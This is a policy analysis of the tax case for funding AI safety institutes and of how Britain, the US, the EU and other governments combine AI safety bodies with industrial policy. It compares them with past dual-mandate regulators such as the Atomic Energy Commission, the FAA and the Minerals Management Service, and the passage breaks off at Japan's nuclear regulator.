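British employees pay income tax and national insurance, a second tax on earnings, and their employers also pay national insurance. At 2026–27 rates, a £100,000 salary yields about £27,400 in income tax, £4,000 in employee's national insurance and £14,300 in employer's, a total of £45,700. A job has to pay about £182,000 to yield the £100,000 of tax in the earlier example.

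Frontier developers pay more than that. Anthropic's British company had 43 staff in 2024 and a wage bill of £12.3 million, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. The average of £286,000 each would yield about £165,000 in tax at current rates. The company also recorded £9.6 million of pay in shares. If the treasury taxed the shares like salary at that value, the total tax would be about £303,000 per job.

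The higher figure is less reliable. Employees usually owe tax on shares only once they fully own them, and by then the shares may be worth much more or much less. Anthropic's social security bill for 2024 was £1.6 million, about what it would have owed on the wages alone, so the treasury had probably collected little on the shares by then.

Google DeepMind seems to pay on a similar scale. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 put staff and related costs at £1.01 billion but give no headcount, because other companies in the Alphabet group employ the staff. That is about £500,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 people who now work for DeepMind in Britain, compared with almost £560,000 at Anthropic, including shares, pensions and national insurance.

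The table shows how many jobs would cover £60 million a year.

| Job | Pay | Tax per job | Jobs needed if half are additional | Jobs needed if a tenth are additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance firm (assumed salary) | £60,000 | £22,900 | 5,240 | 26,200 |
| Well-paid engineer (assumed salary) | £100,000 | £45,700 | 2,630 | 13,100 |
| Anthropic, average wages in 2024 | £286,000 | £165,000 | 730 | 3,640 |
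| Anthropic, wages and shares in 2024 | £509,000 | £303,000 | 400 | 1,980 |

An institute can cover its cost far more easily by attracting a frontier developer than by attracting testing firms. If testing jobs paid £60,000 and a tenth of them would not have existed without the institute, it would need more than twice as many jobs as Britain's whole assurance industry had in 2024. That salary is plausible for an industry with GVA of £80,000 per worker.

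### Are Anthropic's 600 places enough?

If Anthropic filled the roughly 600 places it has added in London at its average 2024 wages, the treasury would collect about £99 million a year in tax on those wages. The institute would cover a £60 million budget if it were responsible for about 360 of those jobs, or 61 per cent. If tax on the shares is counted too, it would need to be responsible for about 200, or a third. If the budget were £100 million, the tax on wages from all 600 jobs would fall just short of covering it.

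The evidence from London suggests that the institute may account for dozens of jobs at most. Sixty jobs would bring in between £10 million and £18 million a year in tax, depending on whether one counts the shares. OpenAI's new office has room for about 340 more people than the company employed in London when it announced the move. If OpenAI pays as well as Anthropic, and a tenth of those jobs are also due to the institute, the total rises to between £16 million and £29 million. That would cover a substantial part of a £60 million budget, but less than half.

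Average pay in the new office could be higher or lower than the 2024 figure. An office for 800 will probably hold more salespeople and administrators, who earn less than researchers. But City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k* found six research engineering posts with advertised salaries of up to £630,000 before stock options. Someone on the top salary would generate about £378,000 in tax, so about 160 such people would cover the institute's cost if none of them would otherwise have worked in Britain.

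Offices also take time to fill, while the institute costs money from the start. If Anthropic added 150 people at the beginning of each year for four years, they would work 1,500 person-years and yield £247 million in tax. The institute's original budget for the four years to 2029–30 is £240 million. The institute would therefore barely break even over that period even if it were responsible for all 600 jobs, although the jobs might go on yielding tax afterwards.

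### The same sum for Australia

Australia's institute gets A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year. In Pearls and Irritations, Chaney says the British institute gets 16 times as much, which fits its £60 million budget at about A$2 to the pound. Chaney proposes A$100 million a year, which would bring Australia's funding close to Britain's.

The table counts only income tax and the Medicare levy, a 2 per cent charge for health care, at 2026–27 rates. Australian workers pay no equivalent of national insurance. The table leaves out payroll tax because employers pay it to the states, while the federal government funds the institute. The first salary is an assumption, and the second is Anthropic's average London wage in 2024, converted at A$2 to the pound.

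| Annual budget | Pay | Federal tax per job | Jobs needed if half are additional | Jobs needed if a tenth are additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$7.5 million | A$200,000 | A$60,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| A$7.5 million | A$572,000 | A$235,000 | 64 | 320 |
| A$100 million | A$200,000 | A$60,000 | 3,340 | 16,700 |
| A$100 million | A$572,000 | A$235,000 | 850 | 4,260 |

At its present size, the Australian institute could pay for itself by attracting 32 highly paid jobs that Australia would not otherwise have had. One medium-sized research office might be enough, but few companies would choose a site to be near such a small institute. Chaney's larger institute would have to attract more than 13 times as many jobs, so the case for it depends on the number of jobs it attracts growing at least in proportion to its budget.

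### Why corporation tax adds little

These sums leave out corporation tax, which large companies in Britain pay at 25 per cent of their profits. Judging by the published accounts, it would probably not be the largest source of tax, despite AI companies' high revenues.

DeepMind's turnover of £1.33 billion in 2024 came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research. Their fees cover its costs plus a margin. If someone in Manchester buys a subscription to Gemini, Google's AI model, the money goes to another part of the group, and DeepMind's British company makes a profit only on the research.

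DeepMind made a profit of £230.8 million before tax, which would mean a tax bill of £57.7 million at the full rate. Its charge for the year was only £28.0 million, mainly because it could set losses from earlier years against its profit. Most of those losses are now used up, so the bill may rise.

DeepMind also claims a research and development credit, through which the treasury refunds part of a company's research spending. At the end of 2024, the tax authority owed DeepMind £90.0 million in corporation tax, up from £58.8 million a year earlier. Research credits are a likely cause of the debt, though the accounts do not include an explanation.

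Anthropic's British company made a pre-tax profit of £2.6 million in 2024 on a turnover of £29.5 million. At the full rate of corporation tax it would owe £650,000, or about £15,000 per employee, compared with £165,000 in tax on each employee's wages. Adding that £15,000 to the formula reduces the jobs needed from 730 to about 670. City AM also reported that OpenAI's British company had 55 employees and made a profit of £4.1 million. It would owe about £19,000 per employee, or less if it set off its £1.2 million loss from the previous period.

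The parent companies do not yet have large profits for other countries to tax. Anthropic as a whole lost $42 billion in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Without a $34 billion accounting charge, the loss would still have been about $8 billion. The British company can still report a profit because the group pays it for its work.

### Displacement and subsidies

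In August 2025, Anthropic hired the three founders of HumanLoop, a London start-up, along with most of its engineers and researchers. HumanLoop sold companies a platform for testing and comparing language models. Any who joined Anthropic's London office were already paying British tax, and their move took most of the team from a British firm much like those that advocates hope an institute will attract.

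The treasury may still gain when someone changes jobs for more money. Suppose an engineer earning £120,000 at a start-up moves to a £286,000 job at Anthropic, and the start-up doesn't hire a replacement. The tax on the engineer's pay rises from £61,000 to £165,000, a gain of £104,000. Now suppose half of Anthropic's new jobs exist because of the institute, and half of those go to people like this engineer. The institute would need about 890 new jobs to cover £60 million, compared with 730 if there were no displacement. If the engineers moved for no extra pay, it would need about 1,460.

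Tax reliefs also reduce the gain. The standard research credit is worth 15 per cent of a profitable company's qualifying costs after tax. For a researcher on £286,000 whose wages all qualify, the treasury returns about £43,000, which leaves £122,000 in tax. The institute would then need about 980 jobs to cover its cost if half were additional.

A special subsidy would be worse value, because the government would also pay it for jobs that would have come anyway. For example, ministers might offer developers £20,000 a year for each new job. If half the jobs were additional, the treasury would gain an average of £82,000 in tax per job, or £62,000 after the subsidy, so it would need about 960 jobs to cover the institute's cost. If a tenth were additional, the average gain would be £16,000 per job, which is less than the subsidy, so no number of jobs would cover the cost.

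Not all public money for AI belongs in this calculation. The government's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, according to DSIT, but its fund invests in British companies, and some of those investments may make money. Developers also give the government things of value. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits may cost the companies much less than that to provide, and the institute may have played no part in securing them.

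### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the VAT that new workers pay when they spend their wages, and the cost of the schools and hospitals they use. Including these would change the number of jobs needed, but probably by less than a different guess about additionality would.

Faster adoption of AI could matter far more than offices. The Treasury cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. In an economy of about £3 trillion, even 0.4 points would add about £12 billion after one year. If the government takes 37 per cent of extra output in tax, the institute would cover its £60 million cost by adding about £160 million to output, or 1.4 per cent of that £12 billion. An advocate should therefore prefer this argument to the one about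 offices, but nobody has measured whether the institute speeds up adoption by that much, or at all.

The largest omission from this tax calculation is the harm an institute helps to prevent. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on the power network would cost the country £10 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, which is an expected loss of £200 million a year. If the institute's warnings reduced the chance to 1.4 per cent, they would save £60 million a year on average, as much as the institute costs. Most of the saving would go to households and firms that kept their electricity, and hardly any would appear as new tax.

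The AI Security Institute's findings on hacking may be worth a great deal even if no AI company ever hires anyone because of them. The institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A hospital's security team can use this to estimate roughly how long it has to fix its systems before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

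Governments do not usually expect work like the institute's to repay its cost in tax. The spending plan that gives the institute £60 million for 2026–27 also gives £327 million to the Met Office, the national weather service, which is useful because it warns people of storms. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending produces £8 of net benefits in the long run, counting benefits to the whole country, not only to the treasury. The £8 is an average across public research, so the institute may not do as well. Finding out would require estimating how much its tests and warnings reduce the chance or cost of serious harm, which is difficult.

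## How do governments combine safety institutes with policies to grow their AI industries?

Most governments with an AI safety institute run it from the ministry that also tries to grow their AI industry. The United States and the European Union go further and give both jobs to one body. Britain kept both in a single department until July 2026, when it moved its institute to the Cabinet Office and left support for AI companies with the business department.

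Several of these arrangements changed in 2025 and 2026. The British and American governments each removed "safety" from their institute's name, and ministers in both countries cited economic growth when defending the change. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped the word, and its new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science. In Britain the testers mostly continued their work as before, while the American centre gained a duty to help the industry.

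### Why Britain renamed its institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) quotes him describing the changes as "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic that ministers hoped would help the economy grow.

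Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained his reasoning in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee. He argued that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI unless it reduced the risks. The institute would study the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Its evidence would help policymakers keep the country safe, and people could then "embrace the potential of AI".

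Australian ministers make the same trust argument for their institute. Kyle did not ask the British institute to attract companies or set it an economic target.

He did change some of its work. He told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He also wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and left work on bias to other programmes in his department. The institute's founding paper had listed discrimination among the harms to test for. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that it no longer saw bias as a priority.

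If people who avoid AI mostly have everyday worries, as the Australian surveys suggest, dropping bias from the remit fits poorly with Kyle's own argument. The new remit makes more sense as a way to focus a small staff on dangers that only a government can study.

The decision may also have been meant to please Washington. Meyer points out that Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris, where JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, insisted it had focused on security from the start.

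The institute still seems to be addressing the danger of AI escaping human control, though Meyer thought it might also be giving up on that. In his letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and the institute continues to run the Alignment Project, an international programme of research on making AI systems do what people intend.

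### A safety institute inside a growth plan

A month before the renaming, the government published its main policy for growing the industry, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 actions. It had completed 38 of them by January 2026, according to DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The department covers the institute in the report's chapter on laying the foundations for AI, alongside data centres, public data and training, and calls safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth".

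The plan's most visible policy is the AI Growth Zone, an area where the government helps companies build data centres faster. Officials in a central unit arrange electricity and planning permission, and try to find customers for the computing power. Zones in Scotland and North East England also get energy discounts. DSIT credits the first five zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs.

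That is almost £1.9 million of investment for each job, because data centres need a lot of expensive equipment and few staff. Much of the construction also had yet to happen. DSIT listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" among its remaining tasks, and companies can pause projects, as OpenAI did with its main British data centre in April 2026.

The government supports British companies more directly through the Sovereign AI Unit, which can spend up to £500 million. The unit gives researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers, pays for scientific data that companies can use, and invests in firms. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes a later competition that offered money to start-ups working on problems including hospital waiting lists and cyber security. Some of the money for industry may therefore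 also pay for safety work.

The institute is a small part of this spending. The 2025 spending review gave it £240 million, about a tenth of the combined funding for Sovereign AI (up to £500 million) and for expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 (£2 billion). UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, also has a £1.6 billion AI strategy for the next four years, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs*, though some of that money may pay for the same computers.

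The ratio is a poor guide to ministers' priorities, because supercomputers cost far more than a laboratory of 100 researchers. The results DSIT reports for each programme are more revealing. For the Growth Zones these are investment and jobs, while for the institute they are that staff had tested 30 frontier models, presented ten papers at NeurIPS (a leading AI conference) and published a study of AI persuasion in *Science*. Although the document was about growth, the department did not claim that the institute had brought any companies to Britain.

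British ministers gave the job of attracting companies to the Global Talent Taskforce rather than the AI safety institute. The taskforce recruits leading scientists and entrepreneurs from abroad. In January 2026, ministers doubled its resources and gave it new staff to help companies set up British offices quickly. The institute had received similar help with recruitment, as a team of government headhunters, some of them from Google DeepMind, had found many of its researchers.

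### The institute moves to the Cabinet Office

For its first two and a half years, the institute was part of the science department, which was also recruiting AI companies. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged that department with the Department for Business and Trade (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The merged department deals with AI companies, while the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government and supports the prime minister.

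Britain now separates AI safety from economic development more clearly than the other governments compared here, at least formally. The minister responsible for attracting AI investment no longer runs the body that might publish findings that embarrass an investor.

In practice, the same people still deal with both safety and growth. Narayan is the minister for AI, and the Cabinet Office and the business department jointly published his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The Cabinet Office also has economic aims. Its fact sheet on the July changes describes the reformed centre of government as "the engine room for driving economic growth".

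Parliament has not separated the aims either. *Guardrails for growth*, the November 2026 report on AI safety, comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the business department. Most of the report is about reducing danger, but the committee also says Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance. It expects this to bring growth and more influence over how AI develops.

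### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, days before his budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced several hundred million pounds of AI spending. HM Treasury set out the sums for security and some of the sums for industry. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual items and reached £621 million, a total the government did not give.

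| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Security |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Security |
| Disease surveillance and treatments | £65 million | Security |
| Centre to find cyber weaknesses in infrastructure | £70 million | Security |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Security |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Industry |
| Research and procurement | £60 million | Industry |
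| Local partnerships | £30 million | Industry |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Research on the economy |
| Chip-design academy | £18 million | Industry |
| AI challenge prize | £15 million | Industry |

Two-thirds of the package's money is for security, which reverses the balance of the earlier plan. The institute's £120 million is half what it received in the spending review and twice the new money for the Sovereign AI Fund.

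The categories in the table overlap. The National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security firms, which is a form of industrial policy. The Treasury also uses each half of the package to justify the other. It argues that stronger security "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here" and will speed up adoption. Narayan, meanwhile, defended the support for British chips and AI companies as a way to protect national security.

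Both arguments may be true, but a programme with two justifications is hard to judge because ministers can always point to whichever has worked out. If the extra £120 million attracts no investors, they can correctly say that it was for security, since the Treasury describes the money as paying for tests, research and technical standards.

### A laboratory that AI companies help to equip

The AI Biosecurity Lab is the closest partnership between the British government and the frontier developers so far. Its scientists will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money, and the government hopes that philanthropists will add more.

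OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The credits let the laboratory use models without paying. Together, the companies are offering up to twice as much as the government, but none of it in cash.

Google DeepMind will do research with the laboratory and hopes to provide access to its models. Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute models and expertise.

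The arrangement gives the companies a public role in defending the country and expert users who will get used to their products. Ministers can also advertise the companies' support, which the HM Treasury announcement presents as a vote of confidence in British talent. None of the companies has promised to create jobs in return.

The conflict of interest would be serious if the laboratory had to judge whether its donors' models were dangerous. Its first projects are about disease, and the AI Security Institute is responsible for testing those models for biological risks. But the laboratory will also study risks from advances in AI, so its scientists could find a weakness in a model they rely on. The institute has a milder conflict, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon support its Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition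 to safeguard AI development*.

The companies may not be free to keep their promises. Two weeks before the companies made them, the American government had been asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models away from British testers.

### The American centre gains a duty to industry

The Biden administration set up the American institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory within the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that these would no longer hold innovators back.

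Lutnick made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Under voluntary agreements with developers, its staff would still check whether AI could threaten national security, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also compare American AI with foreign rivals and represent American interests abroad, guarding against what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

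The last of these duties goes well beyond anything Kyle asked of the British institute. The centre's staff have to find weaknesses in American models and also help defend the companies that make them against foreign rules. If they found that a popular American model was unsafe, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify the kind of rule the centre is meant to oppose.

Comparing American and foreign models also mixes the two aims. In autumn 2025 the centre evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and concluded that they were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. A government has good reason to find out whether a popular foreign model is easy to hijack. But the results were also useful advertising for American companies, and the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, published them as evidence of an American lead. Foreign buyers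 therefore have less reason to accept the findings without checking them, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

The centre was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star, or roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets in a year. In August 2025 the same department agreed to put $8.9 billion, almost 900 times as much, into the chipmaker Intel in return for about a tenth of the company. The comparison is rough because Intel makes much more than AI chips.

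In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A president could not then abolish the centre without Congress, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). After the president ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

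The White House has also taken closer control. Officials at the centre, formally an independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A separate White House task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is studying the risks and opportunities of AI and has 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

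These changes could strengthen safety work if they bring the centre's findings to people with more power than the commerce secretary. They could also make it easier for the White House to withhold an inconvenient result. Because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders have little way to tell which is happening. The British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos within a week of the model's announcement.

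### The models that Britain could not test

In September 2026 the American government's priorities conflicted with the British institute's work. Jones reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 early that month without giving it to the institute. Anthropic said only certain American organisations could use the model, but it was working with the American government to extend access to American and foreign partners.

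The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be held back from the British testers. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations two days before the story.

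A senior American official defended the request as a way to secure American systems first. This is a serious argument, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and early access lets defenders start repairs sooner. But the official also said that the United States was entitled to the first look "because they're American companies". The government had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites.

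On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times described this as a softening of the administration's attitude to international safety work, and noted that Trump's AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents with their models.

The interruption is usually given as 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper stories. Neither government published the original request or its withdrawal. The gap was about a month if counted from 9 September, when the first reports appeared that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. The reversal did not give the institute any right to the models.

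The British government's arrangements made little difference. The institute had already moved to the Cabinet Office, away from the department that tries to attract AI companies, but it still lost access. In America, the request came from a White House office concerned with cyber security, although the centre at the Commerce Department was supposed to be the industry's main contact.

The dispute gave British ministers another reason to support domestic companies. When the government announced the October package, Narayan argued, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." But the Sovereign AI Fund could hardly replace what the institute lost in September. With the new money, the fund has up to £560 million (about $750 million), while Anthropic lost about $8 billion in 2025, excluding a large accounting charge. A British start-up could produce useful chips or software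 with public money on the fund's scale, but it is unlikely to produce a model that would end the institute's need to test American ones.

### What other governments do

The European Union combines safety and industrial policy most fully. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. One of the office's units tests and studies the most capable models, another enforces the AI Act, and others fund research and help companies adopt AI. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, through the office, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The separate units give officials some distance from each other, but they share a director who is responsible for both aims.

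South Korea's institute also has an economic purpose. The government opened it in November 2024 inside a large public laboratory that develops technology for Korean industry. Kim Myung-joo, its first director, described it as a partner, not a regulator, that would help Korean companies by reducing the risks that make them less competitive abroad. A law in force since January 2026 also combines the two aims, with measures to promote AI and rules to make it trustworthy.

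Japan's AI safety institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers mainly to the economy and industry ministry. Several other ministries help direct the institute's work. Japan passed its first AI law in May 2025 to encourage AI research and adoption. The law includes no fines for companies that ignore it.

Canada runs its AI safety institute from its department for innovation, science and economic development. The government announced the institute in its 2024 budget as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, which included C$50 million for the institute and C$2 billion for computing. In 2025 Evan Solomon became the country's first minister for AI and said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits, but the institute remained in place.

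India gives safety the smallest share of funding. Its safety institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme to build up the country's AI industry. The government approved about ₹104 billion for the programme in 2024, of which about ₹205 million, or 0.2 per cent, was for safe and trusted AI. The institute also relies on a network of universities, which may have other funding for the same work.

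Singapore made a centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre does much of its practical work on testing with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a public agency that both regulates the telecoms and media industries and helps them grow. The agency has also paired companies that use AI with private testers, in a pilot meant to build a market for AI assurance.

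Australia's institute is in its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, has separate goals for capturing the opportunities of AI and keeping Australians safe, and lists the institute under the second. So the institute works on safety in a ministry that otherwise promotes industry, much as Britain's did until July.

The table compares these arrangements. "One body" means the organisation that tests AI also has a duty to help the industry.

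| Government | Where the two aims meet | Home of the safety body | Money for the safety body | Public money for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Separate departments since July 2026 | Cabinet Office | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million | Up to £560 million for Sovereign AI; £2 billion for computing |
| United States | One body | Commerce Department | About $10 million in 2026 | $8.9 billion for a stake in Intel |
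| European Union | One body | European Commission's digital department | Not reported | €20 billion planned for very large data centres, partly private |
| South Korea | One body | Public laboratory under the science ministry | Not reported | About ₩10 trillion for AI in 2026 |
| Japan | One ministry | Technology promotion agency under the industry ministry | Not reported | More than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by 2030 |
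| Canada | One ministry | Innovation and economic development department | C$50 million over five years | C$2 billion for computing |
| India | One ministry | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | About ₹205 million over five years | About ₹104 billion, including the safety money |
| Singapore | One ministry oversees the main agency; a university hosts the institute | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre | More than S$1 billion over five years |
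| Australia | One ministry | Industry department | A$30 million over four years | More than A$460 million for AI programmes |

The sums for industry are not strictly comparable. Some pay for computers that university researchers will use, others buy shares that a government could sell at a profit, and the Japanese and Korean totals cover far more than the companies that build AI models. Still, the gap between industry and institute funding is large in every country with figures for both. Australia comes closest to Britain's ratio, with about A$15 for industry for each dollar for the institute.

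Britain also spends much more on its institute than Canada or Australia does, although all three initially made one ministry responsible for both AI safety and economic development. Sharing a ministry therefore does not necessarily mean that an institute will have a small budget. The American centre's budget was already small before Lutnick gave it a duty to industry, so that duty cannot explain why the budget is small.

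A shared ministry lets the minister for growth change the safety body without asking anyone else. Kyle removed bias as a subject of the British institute's work with an announcement and a letter, and Lutnick rewrote the American centre's purpose in much the same way. The EU's arrangement mixes safety and growth more thoroughly, but it is harder to undo because the AI Office enforces a law that the Commission cannot repeal by itself.

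## What happened to agencies told both to promote an industry and to keep it safe?

The American AI centre and the EU's AI Office each have a dual mandate to promote an industry and keep it safe. Governments have given agencies similar mandates before, in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. In four well-known cases they later split the agency or rewrote its duties, three times after a disaster.

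Critics blamed the dual mandate for weak regulation in all four cases. Their evidence is strongest for the US Atomic Energy Commission, whose officials held back safety work that might have slowed the industry. The other cases are less clear, and it is hard to show that splitting the two roles by itself made any of these industries safer.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage companies to build nuclear power stations, and protect the public from radiation. Walker (2000), the official historian of the AEC's successor, writes in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* that Congress was in a hurry, mainly because it feared that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would take the lead in peaceful nuclear power.

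The AEC's leaders knew that a serious accident could destroy the young industry, but also worried that strict rules would drive investors away. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could kill a great benefit to mankind.

These aims soon conflicted. In 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts said there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC gave the companies a construction permit anyway. Its rules let a company start building while safety questions remained open, but required a second licence to operate.

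By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that the buildings around them might not contain a melted core. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, which engineers had hardly tested. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned an experimental reactor in Idaho to test these systems, but diverted money from this and other safety research to developing breeder reactors, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff.

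In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests in which they heated a model reactor core, let its cooling water escape and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the Atomic Energy Commission's methods for predicting such an accident were unreliable. They did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed in other ways too.

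The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme, and electricity companies were pressing for faster licences. When the news came out, the AEC had to hold public hearings that lasted 135 days.

The AEC's engineers may have been right about the equipment. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the emergency cooling worked as designed once the operators let it run. But the AEC's secrecy made it easy to believe critics who said the agency cared more about promoting nuclear power than about safety.

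The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began to change before Congress split it. In July 1971, a federal court ruled that it was failing to carry out a new environmental law. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told the industry that the AEC would act as "a referee serving the public interest" and would not fight companies' political battles. Regulation's share of AEC spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors rose from 3.8 per cent in 1969 to 14 per cent in 1974, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974).

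In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Nixon had asked for a separate regulator after the Arab oil embargo, not only for safety but also because he expected it to license power stations faster.

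### The Federal Aviation Administration

From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both promote air travel and regulate its safety, as Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics argued that the FAA's duty to promote aviation had made it too lenient.

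The federal accident investigators partly blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors or fire suppression in the type of cargo hold where the fire started, although they had recommended them after an earlier fire. The FAA had judged that the equipment would cost too much for the benefit. Its duty to promote aviation may have influenced that judgment, but regulators without such a duty also weigh costs against lives.

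Congress changed the mandate in October 1996, ten months before the investigators finished their report. The new law, *104th Congress Public Law 264*, has a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". The law made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce and deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties.

The heading overstates the change. Congress changed the order of the FAA's priorities, but the FAA still had to encourage and develop civil aviation, and Congress added new aviation technology to this duty. The same law required the FAA to choose the least costly or least burdensome rules for small airports that would achieve comparable safety.

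The FAA also continued to face accusations of being too close to the companies it regulated, even more than 20 years after promoting aviation stopped being one of its stated duties. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft.

### The Minerals Management Service

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased seabed to oil and gas companies, collected the government's revenue from them, and regulated the safety of their drilling. It collected more money when the companies drilled more.

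In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and spilled several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A presidential commission concluded in January 2011 that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a built-in incentive to promote drilling that conflicted with its safety work.

Without waiting for the inquiry, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced about a month after the explosion, while oil was still leaking, that he would divide the agency because its three missions were "distinct and conflicting". A revenue office opened in October 2010, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year later, according to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a study of regulators with competing duties. All three stayed in the Interior Department, so one politician remained responsible for both oil revenue and drilling safety.

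### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had no duty to promote anything, but it was part of the economy and industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

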